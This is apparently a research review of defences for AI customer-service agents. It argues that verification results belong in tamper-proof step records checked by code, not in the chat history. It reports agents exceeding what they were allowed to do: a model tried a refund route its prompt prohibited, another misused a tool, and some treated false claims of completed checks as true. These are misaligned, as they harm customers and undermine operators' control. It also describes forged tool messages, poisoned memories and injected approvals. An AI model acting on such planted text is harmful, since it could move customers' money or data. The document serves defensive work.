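An unaltered message is useful evidence when its source could check what it reports. The program that compared Dana's codes determined whether they matched, so a message that certainly came from that program, about this account and session, is good evidence of the result. The tag would have to identify the program, because the tool label alone doesn't identify it.

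Rajagopalan and Rao propose something similar called an attestation, a cryptographic proof that a particular operation has finished. Their software blocks the next operation if the proof is missing, so the decision depends on a record of one event rather than on how a model reads the chat. They report that their whole system detected every attack they tried, across six categories, without false alarms. They built it on a platform from MACAW Security, where Rajagopalan works, so an independent test would be more convincing.

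A valid tag also doesn't show that a genuine result is still current. If the bank withdraws a pass because Dana's phone was stolen, the tag on the old message still matches.

### Where a protected history is worth the cost

Protecting the history makes some attacks harder. In the shop experiment by Kaya and colleagues, the attack on Claude Sonnet 4 failed without a forged history, so protection would have helped. It would not have helped with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which misused the tool without any forgery.

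Protecting the history is also the more direct defence when there is no required step to check. Russinovich and Salem used invented turns to get models to disclose restricted content, and no database record could have shown whether a disclosure was allowed.

Some decisions depend on the whole conversation. Suppose a clinic's assistant has to judge whether a patient understood what she was agreeing to share. A "consent given" record doesn't include the explanation she received, the questions she asked or the limits she set. Any person or model reviewing her consent needs to see the complete exchange in order.

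An intact history also helps after something has gone wrong. If money from account 417 reaches a stranger, the bank's investigators need to know whether someone forged a message, a summary left one out, or the model ignored the messages it was given. They can't be sure if the customer could have edited the history.

Chat records have already been used as evidence in court. Xing and colleagues cite *United States v. Rinderknecht*, a criminal case in which the defendant's ChatGPT queries were used in an affidavit to infer his intent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs submitted complete conversations as evidence that a product was defective. The authenticity of such records rested on seized devices, later admissions or the assumption that nobody had tampered with the company's logs.

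The four-message chain would not be enough for a dispute between Dana and her bank, because the bank holds the secret key and could write a different conversation with valid tags. With a digital signature, the bank would sign with one key and outsiders would check with a different, public key, so they could verify a record without being able to forge one. The bank could still sign a false history, which is why Xing and colleagues also require the customer's signature. If a thief has Dana's unlocked phone, though, that signature may show only that someone used her phone to sign the record.

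## What should a separate record of completed steps contain, and who may write to it?

Before Dana's bank changes her payout address, it needs to know whether the codes matched. The application that compared the codes can store the result in a step record outside the conversation. That record is more direct evidence than a signed chat history, which shows the result only through messages about the check. The protection it gives depends mainly on who can change it.

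### Who can change an entry

Every entry starts as "not complete", and the application treats a missing entry the same way. Only the component that performed a check can record a pass. At the bank, that is the program that compares the code the customer typed with the code it sent. The model can read the entry but not change it.

*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, the study in which assistants quizzed a stranger and declared the claim verified, contains a similar rule for identity. For any update that comes only from text written by a user or a model,

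TrustedIdentity<sub>*t*+1</sub> = TrustedIdentity<sub>*t*</sub>

where *t* counts the turns of the conversation. In other words, nothing that anyone merely writes can change who the application believes it is dealing with. Abbas and Xu allow a change only when an authentication system outside the model supplies a validated result. The rule extends naturally to other required steps: no message can create a pass or make an existing one stronger.

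The word "only" matters because Dana's code also arrives as text, and in some products the model relays it. The check passes because the code matches a secret that the application holds. If the model could see that secret, it could fill in the code itself, much as the assistant in the simulated shop made up a name and postcode.

The rule is harder to apply when the step is a statement. If a clinic asks a patient for consent, her "yes" is the step, and there is no secret to check it against. If the model decides whether "fine, whatever you need" counts as consent, the record again depends on how a model interprets a chat. The clinic could instead show her a fixed form outside the chat and record which button she presses. It would then know exactly what she agreed to and which login she used, but not whether she understood the form.

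The record also has to be stored where the agent can't change it. Some agents can edit files and their own long-term memory, so Shah and Kathrotia keep active approvals in a separate store that the agent cannot modify. Their design does not protect against an operator who can rewrite that store, so the bank still needs ordinary controls on its staff.

### The same rule in web security

Web developers have long faced this problem. Suppose a website stores "verified: yes" in a cookie after a visitor passes an identity check. The visitor's browser holds the cookie, so the visitor can edit it.

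MITRE's *CWE-642*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers this kind of mistake. MITRE's *External Control of Critical State Data* defines it as keeping security-critical state where unauthorised people or programs can access it. CVE Find's *CWE-642 Detail* (2008) lists cookies and hidden form fields among the places where such state can end up. GCVE's *CWE-642* reproduces advice to store state only on the server, and warns that some programmers wrongly assume attackers can't modify cookies and hidden fields.

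The weakness is clear when the server accepts a chat history back from the browser without checking it. A history kept on the server can have the same weakness, though less obviously, because new messages, uploaded letters and summaries still change the text in which the assistant looks for proof of the code check. A bank that moves the chat to its server therefore also has to store the result of the check outside the chat.

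### What Dana's entry contains

Abbas and Xu propose storing a person's role with four parts:

Role = (value, issuer, assurance, expiry)

The value is the role, such as "developer". The issuer is the system that established the role, the assurance is how strong the evidence was, and the expiry is when the role stops counting. Text from a model can't create or upgrade the issuer or the assurance, so the application should ignore a summary that calls someone a verified developer.

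The bank needs more fields, because a pass applies to a particular person, account and action. Dana's entry after her second failed attempt might look like this, with example times:

| Field | Dana's entry | Error the field helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Dana's customer number | Another customer's pass counts as hers |
| Account | 417 | Last week's pass for account 522 counts for 417 |
| Step | One-time-code check | An answer to a security question counts as the code check |
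| Result | Pending, two failed attempts | A claim counts as a result, or failed attempts disappear |
| Issuer | The bank's code-comparison program | A model's verdict or an uploaded letter counts as a pass |
| Strength | Code texted to the number on file | A weak check allows an action that needs a stronger one |
| Time | Second attempt at 14:06 | The bank can't tell whether a check came before or after a reported theft |
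| Expiry | None yet; ten minutes after any pass | An old pass still works |
| Session | This chat | A pass from this chat works in someone else's login |
| Permitted action | None yet; one change of payout address after any pass | A pass for changing an address also closes the account |

The strength field records how good the evidence from a check is. A texted code shows only that someone can receive messages sent to Dana's number, and a thief may have her phone or have taken over the number. Showing her passport at a branch gives the bank better evidence.

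Abbas and Xu refer developers to the *Digital Identity Guidelines* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Special Publication 800-63-4, July 2025) for established ways to prove and authenticate identity. The guidelines define three assurance levels for authentication, and the bank could store the level instead of a description. It could then require a higher level for a new payout address than for a copy of a statement. The levels apply only to identity, so a company couldn't use them to rate the strength of a manager's approval of a payment.

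Existing logs of AI agents often lack some of these fields. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed such logs through software that checks whether agents followed rules. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times. The software caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3 per cent of harmless runs, because the logs did not show that someone had approved the actions. In Shah and Kathrotia's own test, a standard event log without lasting approval records led to false alarms in 35 per cent of 120 harmless runs, whereas their fuller records led to none. They built both the fuller records and the test, but the result makes sense because an approved action can look identical to an unapproved one if nobody records the approval.

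### From "not started" to "revoked"

When Dana first asks for the new address, the entry for this session is "not started". The assistant can ask the application to send a code, and the application marks the entry "pending". A wrong code leaves it pending and adds one to the failure count. If the bank allows three attempts, a third wrong code ends the check without a pass. If the codes match, the comparison program marks the entry "passed" and the ten minutes begin.

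Once the application has changed the address, it marks the pass "used" so that Dana can't use it for a second change. If ten minutes go by without a change, the pass becomes "expired". If she reports her phone stolen, the bank's fraud staff mark it "revoked". None of these entries can return to "passed", so Dana has to take the check again. That creates a new entry and leaves the old one for anyone who later investigates.

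Permission to change an entry can therefore depend on the type of change. Fraud staff need to be able to revoke a pass but not to create one. The assistant can start a check without any control over its result.

A bank might also let the assistant revoke a pass, such as when a customer writes that someone has taken her phone. This would break Abbas and Xu's rule, since the change would come from text alone. But after a mistaken revocation Dana would usually just have to enter another code, while a mistaken pass could cost her money. The bank would have to accept that a prankster in her account could keep revoking her passes.

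The "used" state is harder to implement than it sounds. Many systems give an agent a single-use token, a piece of data that permits one action and then stops working. Shah and Kathrotia explain that an agent that retries a task may receive a new token each time, so one approval can still lead to several actions. At the bank, "used" therefore has to apply to Dana's pass itself, no matter how many requests the assistant makes with it.

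### Three misleading histories and one entry

Suppose the code check has failed twice and the conversation then goes wrong in one of the ways described earlier. The model's belief changes, but the entry does not:

| What happens to the conversation | What the model may believe | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| A forged tool message reports that the codes matched | The application confirmed a pass | Pending, two failed attempts |
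| Truncation removes both failures, and the customer writes that the code part is finished | The customer completed the check earlier | Pending, two failed attempts |
| A summary changes "reports having finished" to "has finished" | The check is an established fact | Pending, two failed attempts |

The last column stays the same because the comparison program did nothing in any of these cases. To change the entry, a forger would have to break into that program or its database, or obtain the code.

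The record also helps an honest customer. Truncation or compaction can leave the model with the same context for a Dana who passed the check (*H*₁) and a Dana who failed it (*H*₂). With a step record *R*, the two cases are

*E*(*H*₁) = *E*(*H*₂), but *R*₁ ≠ *R*₂.

The model might output a request for the change in both cases, but the application can allow it for the Dana who passed and block it for the other.

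### What the model sees

A model that can't see the record may frustrate Dana by promising a change that the application then blocks, or by asking for a code she entered a minute ago. The application can prevent this by adding the current state to the context on every turn: the code check for account 417 is pending, two attempts have failed, one is left, and the next step is to offer a new code. Abbas and Xu similarly suggest showing the model authenticated information as read-only data that neither the user's messages nor the model's replies can overwrite.

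The application should fetch this status from the database for each reply and add it to the prompt after any truncation or compaction. If old status lines stay in the history, the model may receive a "pending" from ten minutes ago alongside the current "passed", and a summariser may merge or reword them.

The model does not need every field. For example, it has no use for the code that the bank sent, and if it had the code, a persuasive customer might get the model to reveal it.

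A correct status line improves the conversation but can't protect the money. The person typing as Dana can write a line that looks the same, and Ye and colleagues found that models often judge who is speaking by style. A model may also ignore the genuine line. The application must therefore check the record itself when the model calls the address tool, regardless of how the model interpreted the status line.

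### Two platforms that keep the status in variables

Some companies already sell assistants that work roughly this way. Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, has a ready-made identity check. *Secure Service Agents with Customer Verification* (Ozil, 2025) explains it with a fictional resort. The agent asks a guest for a username or email address, and one action emails a code. When the guest enters the code, a second action, Verify Customer, checks it and sets two variables, one for whether the guest is verified and one for the guest's ID.

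A filter then makes the booking actions available only to verified guests. The booking action takes the guest's ID from the variable, so the model can't choose which guest to book for. Salesforce's *Control Agent Access and Decision Making with Variables and Filters* (2025) applies the same kind of filter to every action that needs verification.

Salesforce's *Add Variables and Filters to Topics and Actions*, a tutorial about a fictional shoe company, protects several variables, including the key that generates the emailed code. For each one, the developer leaves unchecked the box that would let outside software set the value and the box that would let the language model use it. The model therefore learns the guest's status only indirectly, for instance from the actions that become available, whereas the bank in Dana's case would show it a status line.

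The same method works for steps other than identity checks. In Salesforce's *Test With and Without Authentication*, a customer gets a gift card only after completing a survey, and a variable records that the survey is complete. Salesforce's *Enforce Business Rules with Variables and Action Filters* gives an example of the "used" state. Issuing a hotel credit sets a variable that hides the credit action from then on, so the model cannot issue a second credit even if the guest argues for one.

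These protections depend on how the developer sets up the agent. Agentforce also has a scripting language, and Salesforce's *Agent Script Pattern* shows how to let the model fill in a variable from the conversation, which is convenient for a customer's name. Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference* distinguishes custom variables, whose values the agent can change, from linked variables, whose values come from an output such as an action's result. If a developer stored "verified" in a custom variable and let the model fill it in from the conversation, an altered or shortened history could again make the agent treat verification as done.

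The shoe company's settings also show why a check's result and the person it applies to belong in the same entry. The action that emails the code stores a customer ID in one variable, and Verify Customer stores the verified ID in another, but the action that looks up support cases uses the first. If someone passed the check as herself and then requested a code for another customer, the first variable could change while "verified" stayed true, and she might see the other customer's cases. The platform may have a safeguard that resets the status, but the listed steps do not include one. Ozil's booking example avoids the problem by using the verified ID.

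Typewise, a platform for customer-service agents, lets developers mark individual tool inputs "Trusted only", such as the email address that determines whose order a refund tool acts on. The tool then runs only if that value reached the conversation through a trusted route. Typewise says this check runs outside the AI, so nothing said in the conversation can satisfy it. A sender's address on an email is not enough, because senders can fake it.

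If the email address is unverified, Typewise sends the customer a one-time code in chat or asks for a reply by email. For any other unverified value, it passes the conversation to a human. A verified email address only identifies the customer. According to Typewise's documentation, the refund tool must still confirm that this customer has access to this order.

Both accounts come from the companies themselves, so they are good evidence of how the products are meant to work but weaker evidence of how well they withstand attack.

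### Long-term memories with a fixed source

An assistant with long-term memory also needs to know where each memory came from, since it may rely on that memory in later conversations. Several designs from 2026 attach this information to each memory, in fields that don't change when the memory's text is rewritten.

In *SAFE-Mem* (2026), each stored claim has a kind, an authority and a scope. The scope limits whom the claim covers, so that a statement about one person doesn't later become a fact about another. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), a claim *q* that draws on several sources gets no more authority than the weakest of them:

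authority(*q*) ≤ min<sub>*i*</sub> authority(*o*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where *o*<sub>*i*</sub> is the *i*th source. The software reads authority only from data that the platform recorded, never from the memory's wording. It also treats a trusted tool separately from the text the tool returns. An uploaded letter saying that a branch confirmed Dana's identity would keep the letter's low authority even though a trusted tool opened it. Only a recorded exception for the same person, target and kind of action can raise it.

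*MemLineage* (2026) signs each memory with its writer's key. The program that runs the agent holds the keys for the user, the agent and any tools allowed to write, so an intruder who controlled that program could sign as any of them. Dana's pass would be safer if the code-comparison program alone held its key.

*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that aims to improve an assistant's answers by storing passages from the conversation, clues for finding them and factual claims as separate types of memory. Every claim must point to a passage that supports it. On 400 questions about 20 very long conversations, marked by another model, the system scored 48.3 out of 100, compared with 40.7 for the best of five rival systems. On questions that an assistant should decline because the history contains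 no answer, it scored 37.5, and the best rival scored 25.

This would help someone trace a stored claim about the code check back to the customer's message. But a model writes the claims, and a supporting passage may show only what the customer said. Jin and colleagues did not test against attackers, and they offer no security guarantee.

### How well does binding a memory to its origin work?

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) addresses attackers, with a formal proof and experiments. In the paper's main example, an agent reads a web page that tells it to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent saves the instruction in its own words. Weeks later, a user asks about backups, and the agent follows what now looks like its own note.

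The agent's rewriting has hidden where the instruction came from. An attacker can also hide the source by getting a trusted tool to return her text, or by planting a claim in several places so that it seems independently supported.

Louck's software saves each memory with an authority level based on the channel the memory came through. Text from outside sources can't justify an action. The agent's own notes can inform its answers, and material from the user or a trusted tool can justify actions. Anything derived from outside text stays at the lowest level, however the agent rewrites it.

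A value from outside text, such as a new payee, can reach a payment only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user authorises that exact action. The authorisation works once and covers a specific tool, value and amount, so changing the payee afterwards makes it invalid. A bank could do the same in the "permitted action" field of Dana's entry by tying her pass to the specific new address she gave.

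The formal part treats a defence *D* as a rule that assigns each memory *x* a level of authority. Louck calls the defence malleable if an attacker has some way *τ* of transforming the memory such that

*D*(*τ*(*x*)) > *D*(*x*),

which means that the memory gains authority without any real approval. Louck used a model checker, a program that explores every possible state of a small formal system. This one had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement for two trusted sources. Defences that judged a memory by its content, or by links that rewriting can break, allowed an unauthorised action in at least one state. The origin-based defence prevented it in all 3,270. Louck then argues that the result holds for any number of memories and sessions, but part of that argument is by hand and no program has checked it.

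This approach works only if the software labels each memory's origin correctly. To do that, the software must tell the channels apart, and each trusted channel must prove its identity. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the software will label the attacker's text as trusted.

Louck tested the design on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. With no defence, direct attacks succeeded in 84 per cent of trials, and attacks that disguised the origin succeeded in 68 per cent. A defence that traced links between memories stopped the direct attacks but allowed 47 per cent of the disguised ones. Origin labels stopped every attack of both types and still allowed every confirmed legitimate action. Each type of attack had 192 trials with the labels, so the true success rate could still be up to about 2 per cent.

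The labels also worked with Mem0, a memory product that rewrites what it stores. Attacks succeeded in half of 96 trials without the labels and in none with them. Louck kept the authority information in a separate record, so Mem0's rewriting could not change it, just as a separate record keeps Dana's result safe from a summariser.

In another test, a model read each memory and scored how malicious it seemed. When Louck set the limit high enough to allow every legitimate action, the model missed at least 26 per cent of the disguised attacks. It stopped all of them only when it blocked everything. A disguised instruction and a genuine note can read the same, so making the model stricter is of limited help.

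The zeros for the origin-based defence are less surprising given that the test software supplied the correct origin and ordinary code refused any action that rested on an unconfirmed outside value. The results show that the code follows its rule without blocking useful work, but not how often a real product would label the origin correctly.

Louck's tests in which the attacker controlled trusted sources are more revealing. The attacker never succeeded with one source but succeeded in 67 per cent of trials with two independent sources. Two sources run by the same organisation gave the same success rate until the software checked for shared ownership, which reduced the rate to zero. Two confirmations of Dana's identity from systems that read the same customer file should likewise count as one.

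Louck also acknowledges that an untrusted memory can still influence what the assistant tells people, and that it can be hard to tell which memory a value came from. For example, an agent might assemble a payee's details from several fragments. One of the supporting studies used text matching to find the source, which a determined attacker could evade.

Even with perfect labels, Louck's rule would not stop the change to account 417. The rule checks whether the new payout address came from an untrusted memory. The address came from the customer in the current chat, so the rule allows the change without requiring a code. Louck assumes that the attacker does not control the user's channel, but Dana's bank doesn't know this until the codes match.

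## How should an action be checked against the record, and at what cost?

A correct record of Dana's failed code checks protects her money only if the application consults it before every change of address. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder used the term "complete mediation" for the principle that a system should check every access to every protected object. They were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because permissions may have changed since.

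Every tool that can change a customer's payout address has to check the record. Suppose Dana's bank has one tool that changes only that address and another that updates her whole profile, including the address. If only the first tool checks the record, the assistant can change the address through the second without a check, even if no one is attacking the system. The check also has to run on each request, because a pass that was valid ten minutes ago may have expired, or fraud staff may have revoked it. The application rereads the record each time, but Dana enters a new code only if it finds no valid pass.

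The bank could put the check in the assistant's prompt, in a second model that reads the conversation, or in ordinary code that reads the step record. The difference matters when a forged message reports that the codes for account 417 matched:

| Where the check is | What it relies on | Likely effect of the forged message |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The conversation, as the assistant understands it | The assistant may believe the message and change the address |
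| Second model | The same conversation, with the rule beside it | The second model may believe the message too |
| Code | The step record | The code finds no pass and blocks the change |

### An instruction in the prompt

The assistant has to be given the rule in any case, so that it can explain to Dana why it is asking for a code. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well voice agents follow such a rule when it appears only in the prompt. Eleven agents played "Riley", who handles card problems for a fictional bank. Riley had to ask for the last four digits of a card, the caller's name, and either the address or the phone number on file, and could not share or change anything until these matched the account. Riley could look up the account first to compare the answers, so the model had to withhold private details that were already in its context.

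Each agent handled 100 scripted situations three times, with another model playing the caller. A third model graded the 3,300 calls, using both the conversation and the log of tool calls.

The agents were good at resisting open attempts to skip verification. When callers claimed to have verified earlier, which is close to Dana's case, the agents handled 29 of 33 calls correctly. The other four may not have been breaches, because calls that never connected or went wrong in some other way also counted as failures.

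Agents were much worse at protecting the private details. They handled only 11 of 33 calls correctly when the caller repeatedly failed verification, and 13 of 33 when the caller tried to find out which detail was wrong. An agent might refuse to act on the card but reveal that only the phone number didn't match, so an impostor would know which detail to correct.

Agents also struggled with another required step, which was to offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before ordering a replacement. When the caller insisted on a replacement without a freeze, agents handled 1 of 33 calls correctly, possibly because models recognise an identity check as a security measure, while the order of freezing and replacing is just this bank's procedure. Chen saw a similar pattern after compaction, when models broke an organisation's own rules far more often than general safety norms. It is hard to check in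 code whether an agent offered a freeze, but code could block a replacement order while the old card is still active.

### A second model that reads the conversation

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) puts a second model between a customer-service agent and its tools. When the agent tries to change something, such as a booking, the second model receives the tool call, the conversation, the company's written policy and a checklist for that tool. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then either passes the call or blocks it with a short message about what is missing. It does not check the agent's promises to the customer or tool calls that only read data. PolicyGuard therefore provides complete mediation for changes at most, and none for private information.

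The argument for reading the conversation is that many company rules concern what people said. Kang and colleagues found 43 requirements in an airline's policy and classed 29 as depending on the conversation or an earlier lookup. Code that sees only a tool call's inputs can't check those 29. But their labels show that 10 of them need only a lookup, such as whether the customer has already taken one of the flights in a booking. Code that can also do lookups could therefore check 24 of the 43 requirements. The other 19 depend on the conversation, for example whether the agent offered insurance. An application could turn some of these into recorded steps, as the clinic did with its consent button.

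In the reliability test, each agent attempted 50 airline tasks four times, and a task counted as a success only if the agent got it right every time. PolicyGuard raised the success rate from 46 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.4, from 72 to 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48 to 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With PolicyGuard, all three agents correctly refused all 24 requests that broke the airline's policy. The benefit was much smaller in retail and telecoms, where GPT-5.4 succeeded on only one more task out of 114 in each.

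They also tested false claims on those 24 tasks, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and checker. In one test the customer claimed that a supervisor had approved the request. In another, the customer claimed to have completed the required steps earlier in the session. In the last, the researchers added a false note about approval to the data that two lookup tools returned. The table shows how many of the 24 tasks the agent got right in all four attempts:

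| Test | Agent alone | With PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| No false claim | 18 | 24 |
| False claim of authority | 18 | 21 |
| False claim that steps were completed earlier | 17 | 23 |
| Misleading tool result | 16 | 22 |

PolicyGuard helped in every test. The paper's abstract describes its refusal accuracy as preserved under these attacks, but it got one to three fewer tasks right with the attacks than without them, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The table also makes wrong actions look more common than they were, because a task counted as failed if even one of its four attempts was bad. In the test with the misleading tool result, the agent alone changed the airline's system in 11 of 96 attempts, compared with 2 of 96 with PolicyGuard. The false note does not seem to have caused either of the two changes made with PolicyGuard.

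Kang and colleagues attribute much of the protection against false customer claims to an instruction telling the second model to trust only values confirmed by tool results. This would help when the person typing as Dana writes that the code part is finished. It wouldn't help with a claim of a pass in an uploaded letter, because the letter arrives in a tool result. It also wouldn't help with a forged tool message, which would meet the instruction's standard. The researchers acknowledge that the resistance to misleading tool results in their test may not extend beyond the specific text they used.

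### What a checker can know from the same conversation

A checker can't make up for missing evidence by reasoning better, and Kang and colleagues prove a version of this. Let *A* be the proposed tool call and *p* the probability that it is allowed, given the full history. A checker that sees only *A* has to give the same answer in every case where *A* is the same. The proof measures its error with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 if the call is allowed, 0 if not). The lowest error the checker can achieve is

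E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + E[Var(*p* | *A*)].

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even with the full history. The second is the extra error from not seeing it, and this error is large when the same tool call is allowed in some cases but not in others.

They use this result against code that is given only the tool call. It applies equally to a model that is given only the conversation when the deciding fact is in a database. Suppose 100 customers have identical chats after truncation, each ending with a statement that the code part is finished, but only 90 of them passed the check. The best prediction from the chat is 0.9 for everyone, which gives a mean squared error of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the checker has to decide from the chat, it must treat all 100 the same way, so it either lets through the 10 who failed or turns away the 90 who passed. Code that looks up a correct record gets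 all 100 right.

A second reading still helps when the agent overlooked evidence in the conversation. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own proposed changes, using the same policy and checklist, its success on the airline tasks rose from 46 to 50 per cent. With a separate checker, it reached 58 per cent. The difference between self-review and the separate checker is only four tasks out of 50, and Kang and colleagues ran this comparison with just one model.

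Two of PolicyGuard's mistakes show the limit. In one, the checker accepted an agent's claim that a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 fare difference. In the other, it accepted that a certain flight existed on the requested date. Both claims were wrong, and the airline's software rejected both changes because it looked up the card and the flight.

### Dana's rule in code

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, software that enforces rules about the order of an agent's tool calls. Agent-C keeps a trace, a list of every call so far with its inputs, its result and any relevant data from the tools. A developer writes rules about this trace. A "before" rule requires one call to come earlier than another, and an "after" rule requires a call to be followed by another, such as closing a file after opening it.

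For Dana's bank, the rule in words is that before the assistant changes an account's payout address, the code check for the same account must have returned a match. In Agent-C's notation, with tool names invented for the bank, this becomes:

Before(change_address(account = *a*), True, check_code(account = *b*), *a* == *b* && output == "match")

"True" means that the rule covers every change of address, with no exceptions. Agent-C translates the rule into a logical formula:

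∀*a*, *t*: change(*a*, *t*) ⇒ ∃*t*′ < *t*: match(*a*, *t*′)

In other words, for every change to account *a* at step *t*, there must be an earlier step *t*′ at which the code check for account *a* returned a match. Here are two sequences under this rule:

| Step | Allowed sequence | Blocked sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code check for 417 returns no match | Code check for 417 returns no match |
| 2 | Code check for 417 returns a match | Code check for 417 returns no match |
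| 3 | Assistant requests a new address for 417, and the tool runs | Assistant requests a new address for 417, and Agent-C blocks it |

In the blocked sequence, the customer may write between steps 2 and 3 that the code part is finished. The trace contains only tool calls, so it excludes that message, as well as any forged chat message or faulty summary. A match for account 522 would not satisfy the rule, because the account numbers differ.

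This simple rule allows too much, because one match satisfies it for the rest of the trace. Dana could change the address twice with a single pass, or a thief could change it after fraud staff revoked the pass. Agent-C's rules can also use functions that read current data, so the bank could add a condition that the step record contains a valid, unused pass.

Kamath and colleagues used such a function to enforce a shop's refund rule. A simulated customer had paid by credit card but wanted the refund sent to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there, although its prompt prohibited this. With Agent-C, the software compared the requested payment method with the one on the order. The agent then refused and passed the customer to a person.

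### How Agent-C checks a call

With an open model, Agent-C can intervene while the model is still writing the tool call. The model writes the tool's name and then its inputs one at a time. If an input has the wrong type, such as text where a number belongs, Agent-C deletes it and has the model write it again.

When the call is complete, Agent-C fetches any data the rules need and adds the proposed call to the trace. It then gives the trace and the rules to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. The solver tests whether the agent could still finish the session without breaking a rule. If so, the tool runs. If not, or if the solver can't reach an answer, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. After a set number of failures, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's context, and the model can do something else, such as asking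 Dana for a code.

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't give developers the full token probabilities that Agent-C needs to rewind part of a call. With their models, Agent-C waits for the whole call, checks it, and resends the entire prompt if the call breaks a rule.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace has followed the rules so far, it will still follow them after any call that Agent-C allows. The proof covers only the software around the model, so it holds whatever mistakes the model makes. But it assumes that the functions read the right data and that no other process changes that data in the meantime. The developer's rule also has to match what the bank intended. Agent-C enforces "after" rules less strongly, since it can detect that a session is ending without a required action but can't make the model perform it.

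The experiments used τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and shop tasks. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the tool rules 77.4 per cent of the time and GPT-5 83.7 per cent. With it, both always followed them. The proof already implies this perfect score, so the change in task completion is more informative. Claude completed 75.2 per cent of tasks within the rules, up from 71.8, and GPT-5 completed 70.6 per cent, up from 66.1. Tasks completed by breaking a rule don't count in these figures, so part of the gain may come from agents completing the same tasks within the rules.

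On shop tasks with the open model Qwen3-32B, the differences were much larger. The agent completed 25.5 per cent of tasks without a guard and 53.3 per cent with Agent-C, but only 9.6 per cent when a small judge model, DynaGuard, checked its actions. DynaGuard also missed violations. In one test it let the agent fetch and disclose a customer's order details before identifying her.

Agent-C is less convincing when the required step happens only in conversation. Kamath and colleagues gave the agents an extra tool, action_confirmed, that only records a confirmation. But the model calls this tool itself, so if it wrongly treats the customer as having said yes, it can create the record that its next action requires.

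### A phone line where the tools refuse

Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, tested a simpler version of the check on a simulated electricity company's billing line. The agent, Rory, asks for an account number, a full name and one more detail, such as a postcode. A verification tool compares these with the company's records and returns only whether they match and, if not, how many attempts remain. Three failures end verification for that call. No account tool works until the caller passes, but Rory can always transfer the caller to a person.

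Once the caller passes verification, the tools act on the verified account and don't accept an account number from the model. A persuasive caller can't get the model to switch to a neighbour's account, because the model can't choose the account. This also prevents the fault in the shoe company example, where the agent could look up cases for a customer other than the verified one.

The design also removes the private details from the model's context. Riley could reveal which detail was wrong because it had looked up the correct answers, but Rory doesn't have them. As Meyer and colleagues point out, Rory could still invent an answer.

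Researchers ran 4,200 calls with 14 voice agents and excluded 402 because of faults in the benchmark. In 99.0 per cent of graded calls, the agent neither used an account tool nor disclosed anything before verification. Much of that result is due to the tools, which would have refused anyway, and the figure includes any calls in which the caller never passed verification. The agents made the right account changes in only 54.8 per cent of calls. They sometimes omitted an action when the caller moved on to another request, or quoted the wrong policy limit. All 14 agents failed three of the tasks, in which they reported that the customer owed nothing on the bill without checking a separate payment plan that was overdue.

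The two benchmarks differ too much to show that code explains the gap between the 99 per cent and the 29 of 33 calls that Riley handled correctly. About a third of Riley's scenarios put pressure on verification, confidentiality or some other rule, whereas all of Rory's tasks were supposed to end with the agent serving the caller. The companies, tools, voice agents and background noise also differed. For the same reasons, the benchmarks can't show that the new gate caused the fall in completion rates from 43–71 per cent with Riley to 17–45 per cent with Rory. The researchers also chose difficult tasks for Rory and gave each caller two to four requests. A fair test would run Riley's scenarios twice with the same agents, once with tools that refuse and once without them.

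The gate's accuracy is also limited by the comparison it relies on. Speech recognition often misspells names, so the verification tool accepts names that sound alike. In 1,027 calls, the caller passed only because of this leniency, and stricter matching would have turned away many genuine callers. The tool still rejected "Kamila" for "Camila" because the first letter had to match. Looser matching would make it easier for a stranger who knew the other details to pass.

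### Customers who are wrong about their own accounts

Honest customers can also wrongly say a step is done. In the electricity company tests, simulated callers declared their goal met in 2,072 calls, but the agent had failed the task in 54 per cent of those calls. The callers had heard an assurance and couldn't see the account. A real customer might ring back the next day and sincerely say she had already arranged her payment.

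In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built harder customer-service tasks that included some of this confusion. They generated unusual sequences of tool calls and wrote tasks around them. They then made the simulated customers vaguer and less cooperative, and added decoy records to the database, such as a fully booked flight on the route the customer wanted. Depending on the test, Gemini-3-Flash succeeded on 82 to 94 per cent of the older tasks but only 28 to 61 per cent of the new ones.

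The scoring covers only the final state of the database, so it doesn't show how often an agent accepted a customer's claim over the records. The unusual tool sequences may also account for much of the drop. But the older tasks belong to the same family as those in the Agent-C and PolicyGuard experiments. Completion rates in those studies could therefore be much lower with difficult customers, though Agent-C's proof would still hold.

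Dana's second account at the bank, 522, could be confused with 417. If she says that she has verified "my account" and means 522, the code still checks for a pass on 417.

### Safety and task success

*The Verifier Tax* measured what happens when a model checks every action before it runs. It used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 2,970 runs of airline and shop tasks. In the checked set-ups, the same model planned, acted and checked, and the checker could reject an action up to three times. The study separates successes in which the agent followed the rules from successes in which it broke one:

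safe success rate = success rate − unsafe success rate

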